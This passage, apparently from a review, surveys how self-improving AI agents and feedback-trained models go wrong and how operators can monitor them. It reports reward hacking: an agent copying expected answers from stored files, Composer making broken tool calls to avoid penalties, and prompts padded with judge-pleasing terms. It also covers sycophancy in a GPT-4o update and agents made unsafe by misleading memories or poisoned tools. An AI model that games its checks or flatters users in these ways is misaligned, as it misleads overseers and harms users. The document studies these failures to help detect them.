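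*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without making a model less safe. A reliable judge does not guarantee this result, though. Models trained with Absolute Zero, which checks answers by running code, became less safe. A correct reward for programming tasks contains no information about which requests a model should refuse, so any protection must come from something else, such as the starting model or the choice of tasks.

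Liu, Fu and Ho largely prevented the loss by protecting the parts of the model that produce refusals. They identified internal features, less than 2% of the total, that made refusals more likely. Suppressing these features in the Llama model cut refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, while suppressing random features had no consistent effect. During self-training, they penalized changes in the activity of the refusal features. The models still refused more than 95% of harmful requests and improved at their tasks about as much as they did without the penalty. The method also worked in runs of up to 5,000 steps and with a model of 9 billion weights. Directly rewarding safe answers preserved fewer refusals and slowed learning.

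Too strong a penalty makes a model refuse harmless requests. Liu, Fu and Ho kept the rate of these refusals below 18%, but a rate close to that limit would still annoy users. They also give the penalty's strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The difference matters because a strength of 0.5 produced a refusal rate of only about 90% in their comparison.

### What agents learn from remembered successes

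Memory can make an agent less cautious even if its weights never change. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through three rounds of real programming problems and write down strategies that had helped. When it could read these notes, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. The share of requests that led to harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because more than half of the replies that weren't refusals did not produce harmful code.

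Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same effect more widely, in agents built on seven models. They gave the agents a memory drawn only from harmless tasks, such as browsing websites or doing simulated housework. The success rate of harmful requests then rose by 2 to 14 percentage points for every model on all three safety tests. For GPT-4o on one test of web tasks, it rose from 37% to 50%.

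A longer prompt alone didn't cause this. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o's rate on the same test was 51% with memories and 38% when Zhao and colleagues replaced them with the same amount of extra instructions. The memories mostly described how to complete tasks, and retrieving more of them led to more unsafe actions. But in some cases, up to 39% for one model, the memories had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so it could finish a harmful task it had previously failed. Those cases reflect greater ability rather than less caution.

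Zhao and colleagues also let an agent store its refusals of harmful requests. This limited the harm, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks.

Remembered successes can lead to reward hacking as well. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In a customer service case, refunds had earned high ratings, so the agent offered one that the customer hadn't asked for. In a medical case, reassurance had worked well before, so the agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, but none did so without the memories.

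*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 11 newer models. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe responses across the four fields. The reminder was an instruction added to make the agent more careful.

| Model | No memory | With memory | With memory and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 62.5 | 32.5 |
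| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 77.5 | 37.5 |
| Grok 4 | 12.5 | 75 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 15 | 65 | 65 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 12.5 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Average of all 11 models | 12.5 | 66.4 | 53.2 |

The clearest evidence comes from customer service, where ten of the models went from at most 10% unsafe responses without the memories to at least 90% with them. In sales, the same ten models gave 40% to 80% unsafe responses even without the memories, so memory explains only part of their final rates. The reminder eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but left them at 100% in customer service.

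Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a model can resist misleading memories, but it was tested on only 40 cases, so its true rate of unsafe responses could be as high as about 7%. The two studies aren't independent, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory was behind both. Because researchers wrote the histories, the percentages measure how models react to a misleading record but don't show how often ordinary use creates one.

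Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that built up its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. In the preceding rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds generally please customers. The result shows that an agent can pass several checks and then change abruptly because of one interaction, but one simulation with ten test questions at each check is too little evidence to estimate how common such collapses are.

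### Changes to tools and workflows

To test tool reuse, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but required more care, such as unpacking an archive that might overwrite system files. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Liu and colleagues found rates of 24% to 56% with the newer models. Neither study tested agents that wrote new code for the second task, so the cause may be careless programming rather than the reuse of old tools.

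In the workflow experiment, an automatic search for the best way to organize an agent's work on programming problems settled on combining three attempts. With this workflow, the agent refused 5.6% of requests for malicious code, down from 36.3%. The combining step favored detailed answers, so one attempt that complied could displace two refusals. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time, all three would refuse 4.8% of the time, which is close to the observed rate. The match may be partly luck, since attempts by the same model are rarely independent. Instructing the combining step to pay attention to safety raised refusals only to 13.1%.

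*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants in pairs. In each pair, one assistant could revise its instructions, memory procedures or tools, while the other stayed fixed. Both worked with the email, calendar and finances of a fictional user. The assistants that could adapt completed 47.2% of the final tasks, compared with 35.7% for the fixed ones, but they behaved unsafely in 43.9% of them. One wrote a tool that left personal details visible unless the caller asked to hide them.

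The fixed assistants never behaved unsafely in these tasks because Das and colleagues had searched for tasks in which the adapting assistant failed and the fixed one didn't. Across all 3,435 task versions they tried during the search, the adapting assistants behaved unsafely in 32% and the fixed ones in 24%. In 514 versions only the adapting assistant failed, and in 242 only the fixed one did. Adaptation therefore made unsafe behavior more common, but by much less than the main result suggests. Even this smaller difference comes from tasks that had been revised to provoke failures, so it can't show how often real users would encounter such failures.

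### Hostile material that an agent keeps

Agents that look for new tools online may also pick up malicious code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the 371 samples. With an instruction to check for safety first, this rose to 69%. The newer models that Liu and colleagues tested accepted the code in 82% to 95% of attempts. A reminder cut the rate to about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro but left it at 87% for Kimi K2. A fixed agent would probably have just as much trouble spotting hidden code, but an adaptive agent adds to the danger by storing the tool and using it again.

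Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, measured how harm persists through saved skills. Their agents alternated between malicious and harmless tasks and saved useful procedures as skills. The researchers then erased everything except the skills and gave the agents three new harmless tasks. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to set up an automation that sends private settings to an outside address, and to save it as the standard procedure. When someone else later asks only for the standard setup, the agent includes the same leak.

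All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new tasks. Learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations but increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. An operator who compared the methods only by task success would miss the increase in harm. However, the share of malicious tasks was unusually high, at nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence.

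Outside material can also make agents safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a live social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own core instructions. The researchers then gave the instructions written by one of these agents to its own model and three others, and tested all four with 30 attacks hidden in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often against every model, by 3 to 20 percentage points, though the smallest decrease amounts to a single attack. Many posts on the network were about security, which may explain the improvement, and a forum full of bad advice might have had the opposite effect.

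Mao and colleagues tried to prevent harm by checking skills before an agent could reuse them. In their method, SafeEvolve, one model rates the risk of each new skill and marks the unsafe parts. A second model can delete or narrow those parts but can't add anything. When the agent later looks for a skill, the system favors useful ones with low risk. With one type of agent, this cut the rate of harm in the new tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%. It also made the agent less useful in those tasks, because some of the deleted steps were needed. A second version, which tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it, reduced harm to 5.3% and kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's. Both versions also retire a skill after it has been involved in enough harmful outcomes, so they need a judge that can recognize harm in addition to one that scores success.

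## Reports from systems in use

Most of the failures described so far happened in settings that researchers had built to look for them. Developers have also reported failures in working systems where nobody had planted an exploit. Some began in parts of the system that few experiments examine, such as the program that reads the judge's answer or the rule that selects training data.

The most detailed account comes from Wahi, whose prompt-revising loops for contracts, compliance and code ran for several months. Most of the loops revised the instructions of an agent that did the work. Another revised the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and kept whichever version came closest to a set of reference scores. Wahi speaks of eleven failures in four classes, although the list has twelve entries:

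| Where the error arose | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4 | Failed an agent for flagging an illegal three-year contract term instead of a stray semicolon |
| The scoring software | 3 | Failed correct quotations because they left out standard wording |
| The reference answers | 2 | Required an agent to flag a single period as a fatal violation |
| The response to the score | 3 | An agent copied answers from stored files |

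### Errors around the judge

In an early version of the loop that revised the judge, the judge's ratings differed from the reference scores by 0.96 points on average. The model that wrote the revisions then replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. With no rubric to apply, the judge wrote prose without any ratings. The scoring program found no ratings and silently entered a 3 for every quality. A constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's 4s and 5s had been, so the average error fell to 0.92 and the loop selected the prompt without a rubric.

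The winning version couldn't tell good code from bad at all. Average error hid this because it favors guesses near the middle of the scale. Checking whether better code received higher ratings would have exposed the problem immediately. Wahi writes in the text that only a human audit caught the failure, but in a table counts it among the edits that automatic checks rejected.

Another loop deleted correct rules because of a wrong label. Human reviewers had decided whether each contract clause broke the rules, and a program converted their decisions into reference answers by looking for a certain piece of text in each record. If the text was missing, the program marked the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer had written that it broke the rules. The agent correctly reported that one agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the judge relied on the wrong label and counted the report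 as a false alarm. To fix this supposed error, the loop deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

The judge had applied the label correctly, so a better judge wouldn't have helped. Testing the new instructions on more cases might not have helped either, if the same program had labeled them.

In early test runs, agents also found the expected answers by browsing their workspace, where results from previous evaluations were still stored. In the run that Wahi reconstructs, an agent found its task ambiguous, looked through the folder, opened an old results file and returned the expected answer word for word. On a suite of 47 commercial contracts, runs with access to the old results scored 100%. When Wahi deleted those results and removed the file tools, the score was 68.1%. Across six suites, the runs with access all scored 100%, while those without it scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

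The cheating was discovered by accident. One of the 47 cases required the agent to flag a period that no honest analysis would flag, and the agents passed that case. Wahi later began planting such canary cases.

The perfect scores were too high, but cheating may not explain the whole 31.9-point gap, since an agent can also use file tools legitimately. In one clean run, four cases timed out because the agent had instructions to read a reference file that it could no longer open. All four passed after a change to the instructions, so a clean score can be too low.

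### Passing with the right words

In the compliance suites, a judge compared the agent's explanation of each problem with one that a human reviewer had written. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, and the loop revised the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at identifying defects.

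The pass rate could evidently rise without better work, but the original 23.1% may have been too low, so 80% was not necessarily too high. The judge had been failing some correct explanations because they lacked a standard phrase. In one case, the agent and the reviewer objected to the same revenue target in a services agreement for different but compatible reasons, and the judge failed the agent. The preamble may have corrected some such scores while inflating others.

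The two percentages are also hard to compare. No single set of fewer than 65 explanations can produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, and each compliance suite had at most 19 cases. Wahi may have combined several suites, or the judge may have scored a different number of explanations each time. If the number differed, part of the increase could come from which explanations the judge scored.

### Six rounds with one judge

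Wahi also tried to fix the judge that rated code, which tended to be too generous. It gave a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the service kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would eventually crash the program. A human expert gave it a 1. The judge also gave a 4 to a library that contained passwords for live systems and silently discarded every error. It detected the code that discarded the errors but classed it as good defensive programming.

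The attempt to correct this took six rounds, starting with the original rubric. The table shows the number of codebases, out of 54, on which the judge exactly matched the reference score, converted from Wahi's percentages.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
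| 4 | Written steps for verifying the rating | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score, not after it | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that a judge can depart from its rubric but is constrained by the order of its output. Reasons written before the score can affect the score, while reasons written afterward may be invented to justify it.

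This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The last version matched only three more codebases than the original rubric, and each result comes from a single run. Repeating an unchanged test usually changed the result by at most one case, so the gain is probably real but could easily be smaller than it looks. The last version also kept the rubric from round 5, so the new order may have worked only together with earlier changes.

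Another weakness is that a model supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores. Wahi had tuned it until its scores were within 0.3 points, on average, of those that senior engineers gave the other 15 codebases. A judge could therefore improve its result by sharing that model's errors. Wahi acknowledges the irony of relying on a model for ground truth in a report that warns against it, but says the alternative was no benchmark.

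Even the best version did much better on the 15 codebases used to tune it than on the rest. It matched the reference score on 80% of those 15 but on only 51.9% of the full suite, which works out to 12 of the 15 and about 16 of the other 39. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, meaning that the revisions suited those particular codebases. If the engineers had scored these same 15, less reliable labels on the other 39 could also explain part of the gap.

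The loops had some successes. On the largest suite, which had 100 contracts, one round of revision raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases the loop could learn from and by 10.5 points on the 19 withheld from it. Wahi considers this the only result strong enough to support a claim that the improvement carried over to new cases. But a 10.5-point gain on 19 cases is only two cases, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

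All the agents and judges came from one model family, so it is hard to know whether other models would fail in the same ways. Most of the suites had fewer than 20 cases, so one case could change a pass rate by more than five percentage points, and by eleven on the smallest suite.

### Six weeks of accepted analysis

Park and Choi describe a consumer web service that ran an agent for about six weeks with no outside reference for judging its work, whereas the judges in Wahi's loops had at least some. In each of 61 cycles, the agent analyzed the service, planned work and passed it to another agent. The loop then read the conversation and the analysis to judge its own cycle, mainly on whether it had produced a new way of looking at the problem.

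The loop accepted all 57 of the cycles it evaluated. During the same six weeks, the service's records of visitors, signups, payments and search listings stayed at zero or did not grow. The loop detected the lack of progress but continued, because an analysis of why nothing was improving also counted as a new analysis.

Later, the reward changed to depend on real-world results, and a separate evaluator began checking those results. In its next cycles, the agent released changes instead of writing analysis.

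Park and Choi state that this single case can't establish a causal effect. A web service can fail to attract visitors for many reasons, and no comparable service ran at the same time with a different evaluator. Better judging might not have changed the service's growth in those six weeks. The change in the agent's behavior is more suggestive because it came immediately, but the reward and the evaluator changed together. A new instruction to release something might have had the same effect without a separate evaluator. Park and Choi report that the agent's activity changed, but they don't report that more people signed up afterward.

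The most solid, though narrower, finding from the field is that the loop never rejected a cycle, so the operator could not use its approval to tell productive cycles from wasted ones.

### Programmers as the judge

An operator can also get an outside signal from users, as Cursor does with its coding model, Composer. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described two ways the model had exploited this signal.

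The judge in this loop is the programmers together with the rules that turn their behavior into a reward. Jackson and colleagues say that the reward is noisy and that training needs a lot of data to make progress. They warn that without frequent releases, the model would train on reactions to an older version, which would make it easier to keep strengthening a habit that was no longer useful.

Cursor measured the benefit of retraining by comparing versions of Composer 1.5 among its users. With the retrained model, the agent's edits remained in the programmer's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. The comparison has a control group, which most field reports lack, but Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users or the margins of error.

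In one of the two exploits, Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. A broken call therefore let the model avoid the penalty for failing. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

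The other exploit looked more like good behavior. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, with no penalty for code it didn't write, so the model learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Programmers often want such questions, but the reward never discouraged asking too many. The share of responses that contained edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward to stop it.

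This habit could also have affected the measured benefit. A model that avoids risky edits will probably make edits that last longer, even if it is less useful overall. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they compared the versions before or after they fixed the reward, so some of the 2.28% gain could come from the model attempting less.

Cursor argues that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people trying to finish a job notice when the model isn't helping, and that each exploit therefore works like a bug report. This seems right for failures that annoy people, but Cursor says it caught the model's excessive questions by monitoring the rate of edits, not through complaints.

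Replacing users with automatic tests wouldn't remove the problem. Cursor reports that a later model, Composer 2.5, also learned unexpected reward hacks in artificial tasks scored by tests. In some of these tasks, the model had to rebuild a feature deliberately deleted from a program. This training took place before release, so we can't infer from it how often the live loop produces such behavior.

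### When users liked the wrong version

Cursor's argument also depends on users disliking the behavior that the loop produces. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company had chosen it:

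1. OpenAI trained new versions with reinforcement learning on a mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers.
2. It ran automatic tests, and experienced employees talked to the model to see whether anything seemed wrong.
3. It gave the candidate to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those for the existing model.
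4. People at the company decided whether to release it.

Users therefore acted as the judge both during training and in the comparison before release. But the loop was much slower than Cursor's, with five major updates in about a year, and people made the final decision each time.

The automatic tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead and completed the release on Friday, April 25. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. By Sunday, the company was concerned enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day.

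OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked useful alone combined to weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It says the user ratings probably contributed because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. This is an early assessment, and the account includes no results from training the same model without the ratings, so we can't tell from it how much of the sycophancy they caused.

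In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) that people who tried the update were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. Their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. If flattery brings people back, a longer-term measure that rewards return visits will have the same fault.

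Removing the thumbs-up ratings from training wouldn't have eliminated the influence of users' approval either. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that releasing an update only if it improves a measure of user retention works like a step of reinforcement learning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, in this case, OpenAI had made many candidates and tested a handful of them on users. This resembles best-of-n applied to whole models. Even if none of the candidates had trained on user ratings, the comparison could still have selected the most flattering one.

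OpenAI's account also leaves out a finding from the investigation that the version it restored, from late March, was one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. The company kept that version because an older one would have lacked recent improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's description of the restored version as "more balanced" may be accurate, but only by comparison with the one it replaced, because reversing one update doesn't undo a drift that began several updates earlier.

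Hill and Valentino-DeVries also identified almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine others went to the hospital. These cases show why a flattering model can be dangerous, but they don't measure the harm from the April update, which was in use for only a few days. Altman and others at OpenAI had begun to receive worrying emails from users in March, before the update's release.

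### A small reward that spread

A more recent case concerns a harmless habit, but it gives better evidence of how a judge's error can spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%.

An optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as all other responses. OpenAI examined the training and found that the reward meant to encourage this personality also favored answers that mentioned creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins scored higher than answers to the same problems without them.

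The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. But as the habit grew under those instructions, it also grew without them by almost the same proportion, although from a much lower starting point. Some of the model's answers then became examples for further training, which could strengthen the habit again.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. Training of GPT-5.5 had already begun by then. That model never had the personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples of the words in its training data and added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress them.

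OpenAI trained these models before release, so the feedback loop did not update a live system. The evidence is still unusually good for a field report, because OpenAI compared answers to the same problems and tracked the habit with and without the personality's instructions. It strongly suggests that the reward encouraged the words and that the habit spread beyond its original setting. The continued increase in GPT-5.5 also shows that removing a faulty reward may not be enough if its results are already in the training data.

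### Why nobody knows how often loops fail

Mentions of goblins are easy to notice and count. If the same reward had favored an ordinary phrase, or made answers slightly too confident, OpenAI might not have found the cause or even noticed a problem. Field reports therefore miss the exploits that look most like good work. Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted errors suggest that these exploits may spread first.

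Selective disclosure adds to this bias. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after users had complained publicly. In an article about the success of its method, Cursor described two exploits it had already fixed. Even accurate accounts like these can make loops seem safer or more manageable than they are. Selection can also have the opposite effect. Wahi describes failures in detail but leaves the system's improvements for a companion paper, so the report gives little idea of whether the loops were worth running.

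A control group would help separate a loop's effects from those of other changes. Park and Choi's field case had none, and Wahi's incidents came from systems that the developer was changing as problems appeared. Cursor and OpenAI did have comparison groups, but a comparison only shows effects on the outcomes it measures. Users probably did like OpenAI's new version, as its comparison indicated, but OpenAI needed to know whether the version was good for them.

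These reports describe failures but don't establish how often they happen. At its fastest, Cursor could release more than 140 versions a month, but Jackson and colleagues don't report how many it actually released, how many contained an exploit or how long each exploit lasted. Wahi logged thirteen rejected or reversed edits in about fifty rounds, but the only problem with some of them was that they included too many examples. Wahi also collected the failures while doing other work and warns against using the list to estimate their frequency.

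The reports also don't show how much optimization a system can take before it gets worse. In *Optimizing the Score*, Wahi points out that the incidents are evidence of exploitation and lost ability but don't show the full rise and fall of true quality. To show that, operators would have to publish outside measurements from every stage of a loop, including the long periods when nothing seemed to go wrong.

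## What monitoring an adaptive loop requires

Cursor tracked how often Composer edited code, and this is how it noticed that the model was asking too many questions. The signal was easy to collect because nobody had to judge whether any particular edit was correct. Operators can monitor a loop with many such signals, but the signals show only that behavior has changed. Determining whether the change is an improvement requires ground truth, which takes far more work to obtain.

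### Signals that need no correct answers

An operator can calculate five useful signals from a loop's own records and a saved copy of the released version:

| Signal | How to calculate it | What an unusual value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Vote flip rate | How often the majority answer to a question has recently changed | The model is still switching between answers |
| Agreement | The share of rollouts that give the majority answer | Sharpening, if it keeps rising |
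| Entropy | The average uncertainty about the next token or the final answer | Repetition or lost variety, if it nears zero |
| Answer length | The average number of tokens | Padding, or answers that have become too short |
| KL divergence from the released version | The average of ln(new(y)/old(y)) over the new version's answers | Drift |

Some failures are obvious from signals such as answer length. When He and colleagues rewarded models for confidence, several runs ended in very short answers or endless repetition, and a chart of answer length would have shown both.

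Operators should measure drift from the version they tested before release, not just from the previous update. Suppose each update shifts the mean of a normally distributed quantity by the same amount in the same direction, leaves its variance unchanged, and produces a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the previous version. KL divergence in this case grows with the square of the distance between the means, so after ten updates the divergence from the tested version is 2 nats, even though each comparison with the previous version still shows 0.02.

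Lin and colleagues, who tracked individual questions through TTRL, propose the flip rate as an early warning. For each question, they count how often the pseudo-label changed over the last W updates:

flip rate = number of changes / W

A pseudo-label that changed three times in ten updates has a flip rate of 0.3. Lin and colleagues found that the flip rate tended to rise while no single answer dominated, then collapse once one did. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high, but only 3.3% after the flip rate collapsed. They conclude that a trainer has to act before the flips stop.

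Their method, TTRL-Guard, changes the training in three ways:

1. It reduces a question's rewards in proportion to its flip rate, and reduces them further if the votes agree strongly despite recent flips.
2. While the flip rate is high, it gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
3. Once a question that used to flip has settled on one answer with high agreement, it skips some of that question's updates at random. It never skips more than a quarter of the questions at once.

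The abstract describes the first change as a response to a falling flip rate, but the formula cuts rewards most when the flip rate is high. The cut can still help, because smaller updates give the competing answers more time.

The table shows average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. SCOPE is the method that weights votes by the model's confidence.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
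|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

Two-thirds of TTRL-Guard's gain over TTRL for Qwen2.5-7B came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, a difference of fewer than three of the benchmark's 30 problems. For the Llama model on MATH-500, TTRL-Guard cut the share of degraded questions from 60.2% to 28.0%, but the questions that still degraded lost more accuracy on average. Lin and colleagues also report the share under plain TTRL as 53.8%, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

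The flip rate may be a weaker guide than these results suggest. When Lin and colleagues compared variants of the method on Qwen2.5-7B, the flip rates differed sharply but final accuracy was nearly the same. They also report that TTRL-Guard works best when initial accuracy is between about 30% and 70%, and that its settings may need tuning for each dataset. An operator who doesn't have the correct answers can't check whether initial accuracy is in that range and would find the tuning difficult.

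### What a confident wrong majority looks like

Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question 95% of the time, and the same wrong answer to another question 95% of the time. Both questions show about 95% agreement and almost no flips. If each has only one alternative answer, both have an entropy of 0.20 nats. If training then raises both rates to 100%, both answers drift by 0.05 nats. If the answers are also equally long, every signal in the first table is identical for the two questions, even though training has made the model more reliable on one and more consistently wrong on the other.

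TTRL-Guard can't separate these questions either. It skips updates only on questions that used to flip, and neither of these did. It also slightly reduces the reward for questions whose majority has never been challenged, whether that majority is right or wrong. Telling a right majority from a wrong one generally requires outside evidence, as Wang and colleagues showed.

### Four kinds of outside evidence

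*Held-out cases* are test questions with known answers that the operator sets aside before the loop starts. The loop never learns from them. In Wahi's system, the models that revise the prompt don't see these cases, and the coordinating agent extracts only the overall pass rate, because details of the failures would help the loop fit its edits to the test.

Even a hidden test becomes less reliable if the operator keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 equally good versions each have an 80% chance of passing any given case. If their results are independent, there is about an 82% chance that at least one version passes 18 or more of 19 test cases, which looks like 95% accuracy. Choosing the top scorer is best-of-n again, with the test as the judge. Held-out cases also become outdated as users bring new kinds of work.

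*Expert audits* avoid this second problem by using recent outputs. The operator draws a random sample of the system's recent outputs, and experts grade each one without knowing which version wrote it or how the judge scored it. A separate sample of the highest-scoring outputs is also worthwhile, because exploits tend to be concentrated among them and a random sample contains few of them.

*Measured outcomes*, such as sales or completed repairs, are convincing only if the agent can't alter the record. In their website experiment, Park and Choi put the agent and the sign-up counter on separate networks and tested the separation before every run. They placed a secret string on the counter's network and fetched it themselves to confirm that the server was working. The test passed only if the agent couldn't fetch the string, even with the exact address. They also searched the agent's output for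 the string after every cycle and never found it.

A *canary case* is a test case whose reference answer could not come from honest analysis. Wahi plants one in a test suite to detect leaked answers. An agent that gives the canary's answer has probably seen the answer key, even if nobody knows how. Wahi treats a perfect score on the suite as the alarm. Checking the canary directly is safer, since an agent could copy its answer and still fail another case. The canary should also stay out of the cases the loop learns from, or the loop will optimize for passing an impossible question.

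A canary can't detect an exploit that doesn't depend on leaked answers. For example, the preamble of standard terms that raised the pass rate in Wahi's compliance suites would not have helped an agent pass a canary. An agent could also recognize a canary and fail it deliberately, although Wahi has not seen this happen.

### Wahi's rules for accepting an edit

In PROCTOR, Wahi's prompt-revising loop, the grading model has only an advisory role. It can reject an edit that passed the mechanical checks, but it can't approve one that failed them. The loop keeps an edit that passes both reviews only if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall.

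Five layers of protection support these rules:

1. The agent under test works in an isolated environment without tools or old results, so it has no answer key to find.
2. The models that diagnose failures, draft edits and grade them can't read files or apply an edit, and each starts a new round without memory of the last.
3. Mechanical checks limit the size of each edit, search it for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still asks for output in the right format.
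4. Held-out cases test whether gains carry over. The system issues a warning if the training pass rate rises while the held-out pass rate doesn't.
5. A canary case tests for leaked answers.

PROCTOR also restricts the examples that an edit may add, because copying a test case into the prompt is the easiest way to memorize it. Each example must replace names and dates with placeholders, describe an invented situation and state the general principle. The grading model rejects an edit that copies roughly ten or more consecutive words from a training case. An edit can still legitimately include a specific number, such as a maximum term set by a contract standard. But if the loop inferred the same limit from three failed cases, the limit may apply only to those cases. Wahi leaves the grading model to distinguish the two rules, since their wording could be identical.

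The 13 rejections and reversals in Wahi's log had these causes:

| Reason | Events |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed the canary | 1 |

The six drops in the pass rate are the most informative, because those edits had passed the mechanical checks and the grading model had approved them. One cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, and only rerunning the cases revealed the damage. The two rejections for too many examples are less informative. The written instructions allowed three examples per edit but the mechanical check allowed only one, so an edit could follow the instructions and still be rejected.

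The pass rate is only as reliable as the test behind it. In the contract suites with free-form answers, a language model decides which cases pass, so the loop can keep an edit that raises the pass rate by exploiting this judge. Results also vary a little between runs, so an edit that breaks one case can pass the test by chance.

Wahi acknowledges several other gaps. The grading model reads text that another model wrote to get its approval, and that model can revise and resubmit a rejected draft up to three times, using the earlier objections. An edit accepted on the third attempt may be an improvement, or it may only be more likely to pass the grader. The search for forbidden instructions finds only phrasings that someone anticipated. No mechanical check can stop a judge from ranking a stray semicolon above an illegal contract term, or from rejecting a correct explanation because its wording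 is unfamiliar.

### How many outputs to audit

Small audits miss large problems. Suppose an operator wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% by comparing a random sample from before the change with one from after it. The usual standard is a 5% chance of signaling a change when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power). With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.8 and their average p = 0.85, each sample needs

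n = [1.96 · √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numerator is about 1.99 and the denominator is 0.01, so the operator needs 199 labeled cases in each period. Smaller falls require far more:

| Fall in accuracy | Labeled cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 62 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 |
| 90% to 85% | 686 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,841 |

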